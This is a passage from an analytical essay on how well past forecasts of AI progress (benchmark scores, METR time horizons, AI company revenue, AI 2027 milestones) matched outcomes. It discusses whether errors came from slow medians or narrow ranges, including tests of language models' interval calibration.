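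| Early 2025, survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 80%, one per person | 40.7% | 77% did |
| Early 2025, survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | 80%, one per person | $30.4 billion | 58% did |
| Early 2025, survey | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 80%, one per person | 0.6% | 73% did |
| February 2025, trend fit | Date of 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 (95%) | By the end of 2025 | Yes, near the early end |
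| February 2025, trend fit | Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 (95%) | After 2025 | Yes, if by September 2027 |
| From August 2025, judgement | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | About 5 to 9 hours | Above 3 hours by April | On track in October |
| January 2026, trend and judgement | Longest 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours (60%) | About 40 hours in November | At the upper edge |
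| August 2026, simulation | Speed-up of AI progress due to AI, November 2026 | – | Under 4% chance of 1.7 times or more | About 1.7 times | No |

RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1.0 is the level of human experts. Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

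### Errors of centre in 2025

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two fit an S-curve directly to the scores, using either the model's release date or its training compute. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from the date or the compute, then convert that measure into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

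The backtest covered all six methods, using 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The models were sorted by release date into four groups, and each method was fitted to the earlier groups to predict the next one. For frontier models, predictions from the release date had an error of 0.082 (about 8 percentage points) through PC-1, 0.095 through Elo and 0.125 directly. Predictions from compute had errors of 0.105, 0.197 and 0.119, in the same order. Some of the test windows lasted only two months, so the backtest gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

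For its real forecasts, the paper used release date and Elo, because almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating. It forecast separately for low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort goes into the software and prompts around a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's own simple agent and 62% with the best public one. With high elicitation, the paper predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench by January 2026. For RE-Bench it had only low-elicitation data, from which it predicted a score of 0.73.

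By the end of 2025, the best scores in Epoch AI's figures were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 82% on Cybench and 1.13 on RE-Bench. The trend fit was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. The root-mean-square error on the two percentage benchmarks was about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair to the method, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that low elicitation might make that forecast too conservative, and because the RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

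The survey's median forecasts erred in the same direction on all three benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88%, but the models Epoch AI had run had solved only 87% of the problems between them. On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low, partly because respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Two methods that share an error like this provide less evidence than two independent forecasts.

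The survey's most accurate forecast was partly luck. Its median for FrontierMath, 40%, almost matched the outcome because the errors in early and late answers partly cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score more than ten times the previous best. The median before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

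On the logit scale, which makes errors on the four percentage benchmarks comparable, outcomes were 1.03 above the median forecast for Cybench, 0.57 above for OSWorld, 0.03 above for FrontierMath and 0.55 below for SWE-bench Verified. On average, the forecasts underestimated progress by 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.34. This average accounts for only a sixth of the mean squared error, so there is little sign of a consistent bias in the survey's benchmark forecasts.

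The revenue forecast was much worse. The outcome was 1.9 times the median, partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate, the outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of about 1.4 and underestimated growth for another 1.4.

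### How wide the ranges were

Respondents gave 906 valid 80% ranges across the seven questions, and 702 of them (77%) contained the outcome. For the five benchmarks, the share was 81%. The average width of the ranges was therefore about right, even though some medians were far off. On Cybench, the score was 20 points above the median forecast, but 70% of ranges still contained it.

However, the 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes. On any one question, the share of ranges that contain the outcome depends mostly on how close the outcome is to the centre of the forecasts. Even if the seven questions were independent, the average share across questions would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Only about four in ten of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%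 to 72.6% after writing its review, and the published share may still be based on the lower figure.

The result applies to individual ranges. A range for the whole group would be wider, because combining many people's distributions adds the variance between their centres, as it does when a forecaster mixes trends. When individual 80% ranges contain about 80% of outcomes, the combined 80% range will usually contain more.

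The RE-Bench forecast from Pimpale and colleagues shows that even a very wide range can leave too little room on one side. Their range for when models would reach a score of 1.0 covered nearly eight years, from 16 months before the best guess of December 2026 to more than six years after it. Models passed 1.0 about a year before the best guess, at least three-quarters of the way to the early end of the range.

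The lopsided shape comes from forecasting a date. If a score needs 22 months to reach the target at the expected growth rate, it needs 44 months at half that rate and about 15 months at one and a half times the rate. Equal uncertainty about growth in both directions therefore makes the possible delay longer than the possible advance. Pimpale and colleagues interpret the long tail as greater uncertainty about delays. Their bootstrap also assumes that the fitted trend continues, so it doesn't account for faster growth from a new training method, though they warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might cause such growth.

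The best score on SWE-bench Verified was still below 90% at the end of 2025, so the forecast range will contain the actual date if a model reaches 90% by September 2027. The Cybench score was 82% at the end of 2025, and the forecast range runs from April 2026 to April 2029, so the actual date would fall outside it if a model reached the threshold in the first three months of 2026.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

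Cotra's range was narrower in time and has held up reasonably well. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues estimated recent models' time horizon at about a working week, which is Cotra's 80th percentile. Faisal reports that these models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If growth continued at that rate until the end of December, the frontier would reach about 50 hours, near the 90th percentile of a normal curve fitted to Cotra's forecast. That is outside the stated 60% range but inside the fitted 90% range of 9 to 63 hours.

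Cotra's forecast erred mainly in its median, because it gave most of its weight to the slow trend since 2019. The range only just included the faster trend. The comparison is approximate because METR has changed its task suite twice since the forecast, and most human completion times in the newest suite are estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI predicted slower progress. Todd reports that most participants expected an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion in July. Cotra's 60% range for those two companies and xAI was $60 billion to $300 billion, wide enough to allow for the faster growth so far.

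Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and reports that three personal forecasts fell inside their ranges and two missed, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd also forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

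Counting hits and misses before the deadline biases the result towards misses where progress was faster than forecast. A record score can't fall, so a score above the range is already a miss, while a score inside the range can still rise above it. Two of Todd's three successes, on revenue and the time horizon, were for the end of 2026 and were still provisional in October.

FrontierMath also shows that an accurate forecast one year doesn't guarantee an accurate one the next. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose from about 18.7% for o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a gain of 1.1 on the logit scale. Another gain of that size would have produced 67% by the end of 2026, but the actual gain had reached 3.1 by September. A forecaster who based the width of the next range on the small error in the survey's near-perfect median would have made the range far too narrow.

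Todd attributes the slow forecasts mostly to misjudging trends. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Todd also underestimated how fast a low score can rise under exponential growth, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes shift the centre of a forecast but don't directly affect its width.

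Company leaders were the main exception. Todd judges that they were slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project's account of very rapid progress, was also somewhat too fast, as events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

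### What a large revision reveals

A forecaster who changes a median sharply may have learned something surprising or may have been overconfident before. The size of the change helps to tell these apart. If the forecaster's probabilities are consistent over time, the variance of the earlier distribution splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome}) = \operatorname{E}[\text{variance remaining after new evidence}] + \operatorname{Var}(\text{revised mean}).$$

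The typical revision therefore cannot exceed the standard deviation of the earlier distribution. After only a few weeks, it should usually be much smaller, because most of the uncertainty remains.

In March 2026, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra replaced the January median of 24 hours with a guess of over 100 hours. The median rose by at least 2.1 doublings in seven weeks, or about 2.5 standard deviations of the January forecast. Under the curve fitted to that forecast, a horizon above 100 hours had less than a 1% chance. The November measurement suggests that the March revision was too large rather than that the January range was too narrow, although Cotra's new guess was for the true time horizon, which she doubted METR could measure. She based the revision partly on one very imprecise measurement and partly on examples of agents writing a browser and a C compiler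 and porting a large game, tasks far more precisely specified than METR's.

The AI Futures Project's November revision revealed a clearer failure of an earlier range. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration it estimated at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Even the fastest version of the group's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If the estimate is right, the outcome fell outside the model's central 90% range less than three months after the forecast.

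A calibrated model would still produce a surprise that large up to one time in 25. METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Applying the 80% share on a logarithmic scale gives a central estimate of $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$ and a range of about 1.2 to 2.4. A true value of 1.2 would be much less surprising. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The probability of less than 4% was for the actual speed-up, but the group compared it with an estimate that also contains this error.

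The revision moved the forecasts by a year or more. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in the update now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The surprise in the speed-up is evidence of a narrow range. The change in dates does not by itself show that the earlier ranges for the date were too narrow, because a 50% chance before 2029 leaves plenty of room for 2027.

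Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 made the forecast slower, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When fewer than one simulation in 25 is as extreme as the new evidence, the revised forecast depends on the tail of the old distribution, which past data had tested least. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

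### Underestimates before 2025

Earlier forecasts give some idea of whether median forecasts are consistently too slow. In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published forecasts of the best scores in 2023 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on the knowledge test MMLU. Pimpale and colleagues cite this as one of the few earlier attempts to forecast frontier scores. Also in 2022, a forecasting tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the average probabilities participants gave to the AI outcomes.

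| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these figures can be treated as the probability, under a normal distribution, that models would do at least as well as they did, which lets the centre of the experts' forecasts be assessed separately from their width. The four outcomes were then 0.16 to 1.37 forecast standard deviations above the experts' medians, averaging 0.75. The mean square of these distances was 0.74, below the 1 expected of a calibrated forecaster. By this measure, the experts' distributions were wide enough but centred too low.

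Superforecasters' errors averaged 1.4 standard deviations, with a mean square of 2.1. Widening their distributions by about half would have brought the mean square down to 1, but every error was on the same side, and the square of the average error accounts for more than 90% of the mean square. Shifting the centres of the distributions would have removed most of the error without any widening. Four AI questions that all depended on better language models are not enough to establish how large a correction the next set of forecasts needs.

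In the same tournament, these forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the extrapolation.

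AI researchers also expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

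### Ranges from language models

Forecasters can also ask a language model for a range, but models were substantially overconfident in the published tests. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions. The questions came from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before answering.

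None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed and the intervals' centres unbiased, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 31% wider to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek's about 89% wider. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is slightly more than one percentage point, or somewhat larger if news events affected several answers at once.

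Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals covered only 68% of outcomes, even though they were relatively wide. For most models, coverage was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on harder questions.

When the prompt requested an interval without specifying 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. More reasoning raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but had little effect on GPT-5.1's. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since may come closer to 90%. The questions covered politics, business, sport and other news rather than AI progress, so the results show a general tendency to give ranges that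 are too narrow but do not provide a correction factor for AI forecasts.

Good performance on yes-or-no questions does not show that a forecaster can set reliable ranges. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports overlapping confidence intervals for the best AI systems and the superforecaster median on a test of probability forecasts. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters still lead overall, with an error of 0.40 on questions from prediction markets compared with 0.59 for the nearest AI system. It also argues that the resolved questions favour short-term topics with plenty of data. The institute's plan for autumn 2026 was to add questions asking for quantiles, which would test ranges directly.

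### Narrow ranges or slow medians

Most of the clear misses in forecasts of AI capabilities are on the fast side, meaning that progress was faster than forecast. Todd's two misses, the four tournament results and the AI Futures Project's surprise all fit this pattern. It suggests that the medians were too slow, because ranges that are well centred but too narrow miss on both sides. The survey's benchmark ranges were an exception, with about the right width and little consistent bias. Human forecasts therefore provide more evidence of slow medians than of narrow ranges, while tests of language models show narrow ranges more clearly.

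But a surprise that affects every forecast in a period looks exactly like bias. The error of forecast $i$ can be written as

$$\text{error}_i = b + u + e_i,$$

where $b$ is a lasting tendency to forecast too slowly, $u$ is a surprise shared by all forecasts in that period, and $e_i$ is particular to one forecast. Outcomes from a single period show only the sum of $b$ and $u$. A forecaster should correct for $b$ by moving the centre, and allow for future values of $u$ by widening the range. Much of the error in forecasts for 2026 comes from one shared fact, the continuation of the faster trend since 2024. Counting it once for every benchmark would greatly overstate the evidence for a lasting bias.

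The experts' average error in the tournament was 0.75 stated standard deviations. The next table shows the coverage of a 90% interval, assuming normal errors, if that error persists and if it disappears.

| Change to the interval | Slow bias of 0.75 persists | No bias in future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 90% |
| Move the centre up by 0.75 standard deviations | 90% | 81% |
| Keep the centre and widen by 25% | 90% | 96% |

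Moving the interval's centre to correct for past bias keeps the interval narrow, but makes the forecast worse if the bias has since gone. A wider interval protects against error whether or not the bias persists, though it is less precise.

The old bias may shrink as forecasters adjust for it. Todd reports using the faster trend by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately after that, and the AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts twice in 2026. Adding a correction estimated from older forecasts to these newer medians would correct for the same error twice. More bullish respondents also did no better in the 2025 survey. Those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, though the difference was well within chance.

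The direction of the error also depends on the quantity being forecast. The survey's median for public concern about technology was three times too high. Naam calculates that the time horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work at 80% success, and 114 times Google's. Part of that gap comes from comparing benchmark tasks with messier work, but the gap is still far too large to fit a general rule that AI forecasts are too slow. Bias in past forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue is evidence about later forecasts of those quantities, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of what AI can do at work.
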